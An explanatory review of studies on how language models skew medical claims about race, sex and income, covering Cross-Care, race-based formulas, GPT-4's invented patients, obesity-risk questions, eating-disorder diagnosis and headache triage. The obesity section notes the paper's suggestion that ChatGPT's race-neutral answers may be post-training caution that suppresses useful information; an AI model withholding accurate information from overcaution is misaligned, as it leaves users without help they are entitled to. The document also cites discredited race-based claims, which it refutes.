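Models' claims about who falls ill are harder to trace to the training text. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often The Pile, a public English training corpus, mentions 89 diseases within 250 tokens of terms for six ethnic groups and three gender groups. It compared the counts with the associations language models make between these diseases and groups. For the 15 diseases with suitable official figures, it also compared the counts with real prevalence in the United States.

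To measure which groups a model associates with each disease, the study used ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". It averaged the model's raw scores for each pair of disease and group over the ten templates, then ranked the groups for each disease. A higher score means that the model assigns the sentence a higher probability.

They compared rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. For every pair of groups, it checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

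tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated ones average about 0. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for diabetes, with the ranking from Llama 3 70B.

| Group | Cases per 10,000 people | Mentions near diabetes in The Pile | Rank in Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 13,062 | 4 |
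| Hispanic | 1,320 | 24,370 | 5 |
| Black | 1,310 | 73,293 | 3 |
| Asian | 1,140 | 28,723 | 1 |
| White | 860 | 129,358 | 2 |

Five groups form ten pairs. Llama 3 ranks two of them in the same order as real prevalence and eight in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. Tau between Llama 3's ranking and the counts in The Pile is 0.4.

The most informative models in the study are Pythia and Mamba, two families trained only on The Pile. Their rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence at any model size. They usually agreed somewhat better with the corpus, especially on gender, although larger models generally followed the corpus less on gender than smaller ones did. On ethnicity, the group a model ranked first was often not the one the corpus mentioned most. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, while the corpus ranked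 Indigenous people second from last for 86 of them. Agreement was no closer for diseases that the corpus mentioned more often.

Chen and colleagues claim more in their list of contributions than these results support. They write that differences in the training data align with the models' scores "irrespective of model size and architecture", but in their results section they call the agreement on the top ethnic group "generally poor". Their conclusion that models lack knowledge of real prevalence has better support. Among the other models they tested, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the median tau with real prevalence was −0.05, and none was above 0.35.

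Even that conclusion is limited, because the templates and the official figures measure different things. "Diabetes patients are usually white in America" describes who makes up most of the patients, while prevalence is how common diabetes is within each group. White Americans have the lowest rate in the table but are by far the largest group, so most diabetes patients may well be white. Multiplying each group's rate by its share of the US population ranks the groups by number of patients as white, Hispanic, Black, Asian, Indigenous. A model that returned this order would have a tau of −0.4 with prevalence, even though it ranked the patient numbers correctly.

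The mismatch does not explain Llama 3's poor result, since its ranking for diabetes has a tau of 0 with the order of patient numbers. The model also ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases. A ranking that barely changes between asthma, deafness and liver failure can't contain much information about any of them. It may reflect little more than how probable each group's name is in a sentence with that structure.

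The results in other languages support this suspicion. The templates always asked about patients in America, so the answers should not depend on the language of the question. But the base version of Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for 70 of the 89 diseases in English and all 89 in Spanish, and white people first for all 89 in Chinese and French. Qwen 1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked Asian people first for most diseases in English and Chinese but Black people first for most or all in Spanish and French. Chen and colleagues have no good explanation, though they suspect the mix of languages in pretraining. Differences in how the languages use the translated group names may also play a part.

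Post-training did little to correct the rankings. Among versions of Llama 2 70B, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation left the order of ethnic groups almost unchanged, and further pretraining on medical text changed it only slightly more. None of these versions produced rankings close to real prevalence. The paper reports that every method made Llama 2 rank Black people first less often in English, but in its own table the chat version, which Meta had trained on human feedback, ranked them first for 86 diseases, up from 70. In Chinese, the base version of Mistral 7B ranked white people first for 88 diseases, while the version tuned to follow instructions ranked Black people first for all 89, which was no more accurate. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

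### Statements and nearby words

Feng and colleagues found that models follow frequencies in their training text, while Chen and colleagues found that they often don't. Both can be right because they counted different things. The cross-entropy argument is about what comes next in a given context. After "Diabetes patients are usually", the frequencies that matter are those of the words that complete this sentence and others like it. A paragraph that mentions diabetes and then, 200 tokens later, a white coat barely affects those frequencies. Feng and colleagues counted sentences very similar to their questions, so the argument predicts the close relationship they found.

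Their searches also show that looser counts quickly lose information about causal direction. Exact phrasings of CauseNet's relations appeared in OLMo's corpus about nine times as often in the correct direction as in reverse (949,427 against 107,070). When the search accepted any text with the cause, a causal verb and the effect in that order within roughly 32 words, the ratio fell below two to one. Chen and colleagues used a window several times wider and did not require a verb.

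Co-occurrence can still be a good proxy for how often text states a fact, if the two terms rarely appear together for any other reason. "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" usually appear together because he played the trumpet, which helps to explain why Merullo and colleagues found such a strong relationship, whereas "white" and "diabetes" appear together for many reasons. Skewed counts like those in RedPajama therefore suggest that a model may have learned a distorted association, but researchers have to test the model to find out.

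### Recall and reasoning

If models only repeated causal statements from their training text, their causal claims would simply reflect that text. Researchers disagree about whether models do more than this. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave OpenAI's models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. The models were right for 97% of the pairs in a standard test, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier methods, which used measurements of the variables. The team concluded that models could help researchers draw causal graphs.

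In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that text contains many statements of causal facts, and that a model can learn the correlations between the words in them. The model can then produce correct causal claims without being able to work out new ones. On this view, a high score for altitude and temperature only shows that people have written about mountains being cold.

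Famous examples can't easily settle the dispute, since a model might reach the same answer by recall or by reasoning. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that widely used causal tests are probably in the models' pretraining text, so models may succeed on them from memory. Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research, who co-wrote the paper, also helped produce the 97% result. He and his colleagues call for tests built on scientific findings too new for the models to have read.

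*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* uses an invented world with a known causal graph and simple true-or-false rules for how each variable depends on its causes. The experimenters turn observations from this world into text, train models on it, and test whether the models can work out what would follow from an observation or an intervention. The models learned more than isolated sentences. They picked up individual mechanisms but struggled to combine them into chains that were not in the training text.

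Stored knowledge can also interfere with reasoning. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) tests what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. In one example, the model must assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then answer whether rain helps cactuses grow. The correct answer follows from the assumption, but as the title indicates, models had difficulty setting aside what they had learned. A doctor might run into the same problem when giving a model a new trial result that conflicts with twenty years of articles.

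Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*. They argue that next-word prediction learns correlations and so provides no theoretical basis for causal reasoning. They would let models help search for causal relations but never decide whether one exists. The restriction may be prudent in medicine, but the argument rules out too much, because a training goal does not limit what a model can learn in order to meet it. For example, doing a calculation helps a model predict the calculation's last line. The evidence from invented worlds is more persuasive than this argument, although it concerns particular models and may not hold for stronger ones.

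Better reasoning would not necessarily remove a model's medical bias. A model that can reason could use articles on publication bias to discount overly optimistic published results, but it could also infer a false claim from two true ones. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of death, and that certain drugs suppressed them. Many inferred that the drugs would save lives, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of them increased deaths. A model could draw such an inference about a new drug even if nobody had written it down, so a search of its training text would not find the source.

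### Findings without their limits

A model can also distort a finding when it summarises the text that reports it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes that widen a claim: dropping the reference to the people studied, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, "the drug reduced pain in the patients we studied" can become "the drug reduces pain".

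Most of the models broadened the claims, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so most often, in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human-written ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Frequency could explain part of this. Writers who repeat a finding often leave out its conditions, as happened with the 1980 letter on opioids, so short unqualified claims are common in training text. Post-training may add to the problem if raters prefer simple, confident answers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not trace the cause, and they compared each summary only with its own source, so other evidence may support some of the broader claims.

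## Skewed claims about who gets a disease and why

A model may exaggerate a real difference between groups of patients, report one that doesn't exist, or repeat a claim about group differences that doctors once accepted but later evidence refuted. To tell these errors apart, researchers need a reliable reference, such as national disease figures or a current guideline, and for some questions no good reference exists.

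### Refuted claims about race

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude all made discredited claims about race. They asked each chatbot the same nine questions five times. Some questions concerned formulas that use a patient's race, and others came from a 2016 study of false beliefs about race among medical students and junior doctors. Two doctors checked the answers for discredited claims, and a third settled disagreements.

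When asked how to calculate kidney function, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the race multiplier that American kidney specialists had abandoned in 2021. They did so even when the question did not mention race. Some answers justified the multiplier by claiming that Black people have different muscle mass. When asked about lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only if the question specified a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer gave normal values for Black people that were 10–15% lower than for white people of the same age and size. Next-word training would produce this contrast if explanations of the old kidney formula usually include the multiplier, while explanations of lung tests mention race mainly in passages already about race. This explanation is a guess because the developers have not published their training text.

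A lower "normal" value can hide disease. Suppose a man can breathe out 3.1 litres and the normal value for his age and height is 4 litres. He is at 78% of normal, so a clinic that investigates anything below 80% would examine him further. If the clinic lowers the normal value to 3.5 litres because he is Black, he is at 89% and the clinic does not investigate.

The kidney and lung formulas were both based on measured average differences between racial groups, which were wrongly treated as fixed biological differences. The muscle explanation for the kidney formula relies on weak evidence that race affects muscle mass and that muscle mass in turn affects creatinine. Lower average lung capacity could come from polluted air or childhood illness, which a doctor should want to detect.

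All four models repeated the claim that Black and white skin differ in thickness, which does not seem to be true. As limited evidence against it, Omiye and colleagues cite a 2000 study that measured skin with calipers and found similar thickness in Black and white women.

The models did better on well-known false claims. All of them denied that white people have larger brains than Black people, and GPT-4 denied a racial difference in pain threshold in all five runs. But some of Claude's answers claimed that there was a biological difference and named a receptor to explain it. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected answers to sensitive questions where misinformation is well known. If so, such feedback could easily miss an obsolete formula that few raters recognise.

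Omiye and colleagues counted any discredited claim as a failure, so their test is better evidence of what the models could produce than of how often they produced it. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put the same nine questions to Google's medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 rejected the false premises about lung capacity and brain size, but some of the behaviour found in the earlier test remained. The five raters also disagreed about what counted as bias, and no more than three of them flagged any one answer.

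### GPT-4's invented patients

Most skewed claims are less blatant than a discredited formula. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short descriptions of patients with 18 diseases, as a teacher might for medical students. They ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each per disease, producing 1,000 patients for every disease. They judged the results against the demographic make-up of US patients in published studies. *Seeds of Stereotypes* later compared GPT-4's example patients with online text.

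GPT-4 exaggerated some real differences in who gets a disease. Of the 1,000 patients it generated with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but they make up only about a third of US patients. Women make up about three quarters of Americans with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis, but they made up 96–97% of GPT-4's patients with those diseases whose gender was stated.

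For diseases that affect men and women at similar rates, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, most of the patients GPT-4 described were men. It also generally described too few Hispanic and Asian patients for diseases other than tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

Zack and colleagues found that the skew changed little when they varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1. A low temperature can turn a modest majority into a near-unanimous one, but at a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the skew must already have been in those probabilities.

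When the user claimed to teach medicine in Canada or Norway, GPT-4 produced more white patients for most diseases. But it still overrepresented Black patients among sarcoidosis cases compared with US figures.

GPT-4 may have been following the request, since someone who asks for one case of sarcoidosis probably wants a typical one. A textbook author could choose a Black woman for the same reason without believing that nearly all patients are Black women. The test therefore can't show what percentage GPT-4 would have given if asked, but it does show what a class of students would see if each requested a case.

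### The same test on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them avoid stereotypes. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept the same 18 diseases and published US figures, specified a US population in the prompts, and collected 36,000 patient descriptions. They counted a disease as significantly misrepresented when a group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

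| Model | Median error in the share of Black patients | Diseases misrepresented by race | Diseases misrepresented by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 study) | +15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | +44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The only improvement was that o3-mini did slightly better on gender. Even that means little, because two of the 18 diseases are prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, where a model can hardly get the gender wrong. Both models still exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority, and they still greatly overrepresented Black patients in the usual diseases, including sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. The study reports no skew that reversed direction, and the errors on race became larger.

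The figures for GPT-4 come from the earlier paper, so differences in the prompts may explain part of the change. Docking and colleagues argue that naming the United States should have made the newer models more accurate, if anything.

They also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before 20 of its descriptions. It used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to choose a patient's race or gender, but cited no figures. Twenty is a small sample, but it suggests how reasoning could make the skew worse. If a model repeatedly picks a Black patient because high blood pressure is more prevalent in Black people, a moderate difference in risk becomes a nearly uniform set of patients. The inference also confuses a group's risk with its share of patients, as the templates in *Cross-Care* did.

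### Which child is at risk, and from what

Claims about causes are harder to score than claims about who is ill. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, on childhood obesity. Each question described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and stated that "all other conditions are equal". It then asked which child had the higher risk of obesity.

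The questions covered six topics: general risk, diet, physical activity, sleep, mental health and genetics. In one version neither child had a known risk factor, and in the other both had the same one, such as a diet of highly processed food or less than nine hours of sleep a night. The researchers asked each question three times and recorded the majority answer. The table shows the number of topics, out of six, on which each model picked the child named in the column heading when both children had the risk factor.

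| Model | Black child over white child | Hispanic child over white child | Low-income child over high-income child |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Whether these answers are correct depends on how one reads the question. In US surveys, obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children than among white children, so most of the answers are right as statements about populations. But the question held everything else equal. If the gap between groups arises through mediators such as food, housing and income, two children who are equal in all of them should have equal risk. On this reading, an answer that still picks the Black child mistakes a real association between race and obesity for a direct causal effect.

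The same criticism applies to income, which also affects weight through food, sleep and exercise. ChatGPT rated the Black and white children as equal on all six topics but picked the low-income child on five. If it had been applying the "all other conditions are equal" clause, it should have treated income the same way. Its caution about race therefore probably comes from post-training on a sensitive subject. The paper also raises the possibility that such caution suppresses useful information.

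The study supplied the causes itself and recorded which child the models picked, so it does not show which causes they would have named unprompted for each group. Still, some pairings stand out:

- When both children had an anxiety disorder, all seven models picked the girl over the boy.
- When both ate highly processed food or slept too little, at least six of the seven picked the Hispanic child over the white child.
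- When both had two obese parents, every model except ChatGPT picked the Black, Hispanic and Asian child over the white child.

The last result is the most worrying. Both children in the prompt had the same family history, so nothing suggested that one had inherited a greater risk. US surveys also don't support choosing the Asian child, since they find less obesity among Asian and white children than among Black and Hispanic children. Asian people tend to develop related illnesses at a lower body weight, but this is only a partial defence because the question was about obesity.

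The researchers also asked about a child whose race, sex and background they did not specify, and checked whether the answer mentioned any cause outside the family's own behaviour, such as access to food, housing or neighbourhood safety. Based on their pass rates, only about 20 of 126 answers did. The models picked the poorer child in 40 of 42 comparisons, but when asked an ordinary question they seldom mentioned the conditions that make poverty a risk, so a parent could conclude that obesity is simply a matter of bad habits.

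The paper's text and tables do not always match, so its numbers should be read with some caution. For example, it reports that all seven models picked the Hispanic child on both diet and sleep, but its table shows ChatGPT doing so on only one topic. It also suggests that training text leads Chinese models to pick the urban child as the one at risk, but Qwen, a Chinese model, picked the rural child on all six topics.

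Cancer is a smaller example of models linking a cause of disease to particular groups. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024) found that ChatGPT and Gemini linked Black and Hispanic patients with substance abuse more often than white or Asian patients. The three chatbots in the study did not consistently overrepresent Black and Hispanic people among cancer patients. A model can therefore describe roughly the right mix of patients but still give a skewed account of why they fell ill.

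### Diagnoses that change with the patient's description

A skewed idea of who gets a disease can change a model's diagnosis of an individual. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 patient descriptions. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and half described weight loss and poor appetite that could also point to depression. Each description opened with the patient's gender, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence, which the researchers varied while keeping the symptoms the same.

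The researchers asked ten models from five developers for a single diagnosis. The models were fairly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. In the clear cases, nearly every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was, but the results for the ambiguous cases were very different. The researchers used "Latine", a gender-neutral form of Latino. The 15% in the table is derived from their other figures.

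| Patient's race or ethnicity | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | 15% |

The paper describes Latine patients as "over 9 times more likely" than white patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. That figure is an odds ratio. The percentages, 71% and 25%, differ by a factor of about three.

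The format also magnified small differences in probability. The models had to name one diagnosis, and the researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A model that gave depression a 55% probability and the alternative 45% would then answer "depression" about 88% of the time, so the percentages in the table can't be read as the models' original probabilities.

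The averages also hide a racial gap that ran in opposite directions for men and women. None of the 720 answers about white women was depression, so about half of those about white men must have been. Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that white men had. The higher overall rate among Black patients therefore came entirely from women, roughly nine in ten of whom must have received that diagnosis. No familiar stereotype predicts this, and it would be surprising if a word or two in the opening passage had such an effect across ten models. McCalla and colleagues state that a script kept the symptoms identical, and they have published the descriptions, but the result needs repeating with newly written cases before anyone relies on its size.

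The models diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men, contrary to the stereotype of anorexia as a young woman's disease. They also diagnosed depression less often in women. About 45% of women received a label other than anorexia or depression, compared with 21% of men. Those labels included other eating disorders, so the models did not necessarily miss eating problems in women.

The researchers wrote these cases to allow more than one reasonable diagnosis, so the test is whether the same symptoms lead to the same answer. National figures would be an unreliable standard. McCalla and colleagues cite evidence that doctors miss anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients because they expect to see it in affluent white girls. Official counts then understate the disease in those groups, and a model that matched the counts would repeat the doctors' mistake.

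Other tests of diagnosis have found little or no effect of race. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy when it worked from text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together showed four small differences. The researchers made 108 such comparisons across the three models, and about five would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) also includes a study that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

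These findings are compatible with the eating-disorder study. A patient's race has little effect on the answer when the case contains strong evidence, as the clear cases of anorexia did, and more effect when the evidence is weak.

### When a group difference is useful

When the symptoms are unclear, a good doctor also relies more on background knowledge, such as lupus being far more common in women. *The indispensability of race in medicine* (2023) defends the use of race in medicine against scholars who want to remove racial terms from it altogether. On this view, a model that gives different answers for different groups may simply be using background knowledge.

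The objection holds for true differences, but only if the model gets their size right. Black people make up about 12% of the US population and about a third of its sarcoidosis patients, which makes their risk roughly 3.6 times that of everyone else. If GPT-4's invented patients were a real sample, the ratio would be about 200. Suppose a set of symptoms gives a Black patient a 50% chance of having sarcoidosis. With the true ratio, a patient of another race with the same symptoms has a 22% chance, which is ample reason to investigate. With GPT-4's ratio, the chance is 0.5%, and a doctor might reasonably look for something else.

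Sensible use of prevalence does not explain GPT-4's diagnoses either. Zack and colleagues gave it 19 teaching cases, chosen because the likely diagnoses should not depend on race or gender. In seven of them, changing the patient's race or gender significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In one of these, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. It ranked gonorrhoea first for the rest. Across the cases, it did not consistently do better for groups in which the correct disease was more common.

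Race is also a poor substitute for the information a doctor needs. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*, from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, argues that race does not reliably indicate genetic differences and should not determine care. When the hospital group adopted a kidney equation that leaves out race, one in three of its Black patients were reclassified. Where a gene or an exposure explains a difference between groups, a doctor can often test for it directly. Sex is harder to replace in a disease such as lupus, because nobody fully understands what causes the difference between men and women.

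Even an accurate estimate of how much more often a disease affects one group can mislead if a model doesn't consider other diagnoses. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on identical descriptions of a patient with persistent headaches, morning nausea and blurred vision. For young women, the models tended to settle on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour or other growth among the possible diagnoses. Doctors diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension only after a scan has ruled out a tumour, which can cause the same symptoms.

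## Skewed advice on urgency and treatment

A model's guess at the diagnosis can change its advice on how soon to see a doctor. In Wong's headache study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an emergency department to a 25-year-old man in 29 of 30 runs, but to a 25-year-old woman with identically worded symptoms in 2 of 30.

### Changing one detail at a time

Wong's test uses counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one detail. Every prompt described two weeks of constant headache that painkillers didn't relieve, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and occasional spots in the patient's sight. The last sentence gave the patient's age and, in all but one version, sex.

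In hospital records, men and women with headaches may also differ in weight, medical history or how long they waited before seeking help, and any of these could explain a difference in the advice they got. In a counterfactual pair, the researcher sets the patient's sex and leaves everything else alone. This is an intervention in the same sense as scrubbing yellowed fingers clean. For a fixed description of symptoms, the test measures

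Pr(emergency care | do(woman)) − Pr(emergency care | do(man))

One pair of answers can't establish this difference, because the model picks words partly at random. A model that recommends emergency care half the time will contradict itself in half of all pairs, even if both prompts are the same. Researchers therefore run each prompt many times and compare the rates. With 30 runs, a true rate of 50% will usually give an observed rate between 32% and 68%, so Wong's test could easily miss a gap of ten points. More runs reduce this random error, but researchers need new prompts to test whether the gap holds for other cases or wordings.

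Testing a prompt that omits a demographic detail, such as sex, helps to show which group's advice has shifted. GPT-5.4-mini recommended emergency care in every run for a 38-year-old of unstated sex, in 93% of runs for a 38-year-old man, and in 73% for a 38-year-old woman, so specifying a woman lowered the rate much more than specifying a man.

But a model may still treat one sex as more probable when the prompt states neither, so such a baseline is not neutral. When a 38-year-old patient's sex was not stated, Gemini 3.5 Flash's diagnoses were close to those it gave for women. It named idiopathic intracranial hypertension, the pressure disorder typical of young women, in 93% of those runs, compared with 100% for women and 27% for men.

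### A headache at 25, 38 and 65

Wong collected 630 answers, 30 for each version of the patient from each of three models. The table shows how often the answers recommended emergency care.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
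| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap at 25 is statistically significant for all three models, although the evidence for Gemini is weaker than stated in the abstract (p = 0.011, not below 0.001). The low sampling temperature of 0.3 may have widened the gap.

Wong explains the gap by arguing that a patient's sex and age affect the diagnosis, which affects the urgency and therefore the recommended action. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is five to nine times as common in women as in men, so it is a sensible first guess for a young woman with these symptoms. Outpatient clinics usually manage it, so a model that gives this diagnosis recommends a doctor's appointment, whereas a possible tumour calls for an immediate scan. The models rated severity at roughly 7 to 9 out of 10 for everyone, so the gap does not come from rating the women as less ill.

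Claude's answers for 25-year-olds fit this account fairly well. It named the pressure disorder in all 30 runs for men and all 30 for women. For men, it also listed a tumour or other mass in 97% of runs, and it sent them to emergency care in the same share of runs. The study does not report how often Claude listed a mass for women.

The other results fit this pattern less well. GPT-5.4-mini never mentioned a mass for 25-year-old women and mentioned one in only a third of runs for men, yet it sent two thirds of the men to emergency care. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of runs for 25-year-old women but sent none of them to emergency care. Claude diagnosed the pressure disorder in 87% of runs for 38-year-old women but sent all of them to emergency care. So the named diagnosis alone doesn't determine the advice, and a patient's sex may also affect urgency in some other way. Stating the diagnosis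 in the prompt and changing only the patient's sex could test this, but Wong did not run that experiment.

The results at 65 are the best evidence that the diagnosis matters. The pressure disorder is rare at that age, and Gemini never listed it for either sex. If Gemini simply rated women's symptoms as less serious, there should have been a gap at 65 too, but it recommended emergency care for 90% of both men and women. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini recommended emergency care for everyone of that age, so their results could not show a gap.

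Wong did not ask doctors what they would have advised, so the study can't show which sex received better advice. Many of the answers that recommended an ordinary appointment for women also called for prompt assessment, but Wong recorded only whether an answer recommended emergency care, an appointment or self-care.

### When a correct base rate gives bad advice

The models were right that the pressure disorder is more common in young women, but this may still be a poor reason to delay a scan. To see why, suppose the following numbers of young adults in a city develop these symptoms in a year. The figures are invented, except for the eightfold sex difference in the pressure disorder, which is within the range Wong cites.

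| Cause | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 20 | 20 |
| Idiopathic intracranial hypertension | 20 | 160 |
| Something else | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 220 |

The pressure disorder is the most likely diagnosis for a woman, at 73%. Her chance of a tumour is 9%, compared with 25% for a man. But as many women as men have tumours, and a model that acts on the most likely diagnosis delays the scan for all 20 women with tumours.

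Advice about urgency also has to take account of the cost of being wrong. If only tumours mattered, an emergency visit would be worthwhile when

chance of a tumour × harm of a delay > cost of a visit

Going to hospital is the right advice for the men if the harm of a delay is more than 4 times the burden of a visit, and for the women if it is more than 11 times. If missing a tumour for several weeks is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip, both sexes should go. A correct base rate justifies different advice for men and women only if the ratio lies between 4 and 11. This can happen, for example, when a delay does little harm or when emergency departments are so crowded that each extra visit does considerable harm to other patients.

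In this case the calculation also leaves out a reason to send women. The more probable diagnosis, idiopathic intracranial hypertension, can permanently damage a patient's sight if doctors don't treat it promptly.

Wong concludes that a model should judge urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis. Developers could do this by having the model consider every dangerous condition consistent with the symptoms, including the less probable ones.

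Advice can also be equally bad for men and women, so a test that only compares the two would not detect a tool that underestimates the urgency of everyone's symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

### Urgency, scans and mental health referrals

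While Wong tested one set of symptoms, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested hundreds in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that nine models made more than 1.7 million recommendations for 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The backgrounds differed in race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity, while the clinical details stayed the same.

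The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They more often recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI for patients with high incomes, and no further tests for patients with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns held after a correction for the number of comparisons, and that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) uses a different baseline for the same result, describing it as six to seven times the clinically appropriate rate.

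An earlier version of the study gives a better idea of how large the shifts were. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 synthetic cases, 23 labels and an unlabelled control. They asked four questions about each:

- Is the case urgent?
- Does the patient need no tests, basic tests, basic imaging or advanced imaging?
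- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, or enter a ward or intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

The nine models gave 432,000 answers in total. Omar and colleagues converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each labelled group's average was from the control's. The table shows the average distance, as a percentage of the scale, for the least and most affected models.

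| Question | Smallest average shift | Largest average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Further tests | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) |
| Level of care | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen 2 72B) |

Across all models, labelling a patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score slightly, by less than 0.02. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences on urgency, and four did on testing. Shifts in mental health assessment were more than ten times as large in some models. These shifts also varied greatly between models. Qwen 2 72B's average shift on mental health was eleven times that of Gemma 2 9B, although Omar and colleagues write that neither the size nor the type of a model affected its bias.

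One case described a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but not when the patient had no label. Two doctors found no clinical reason for the assessment. GPT-4o often defended such recommendations by saying that the group is more vulnerable to mental illness. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, but the back pain was not a sign of it.

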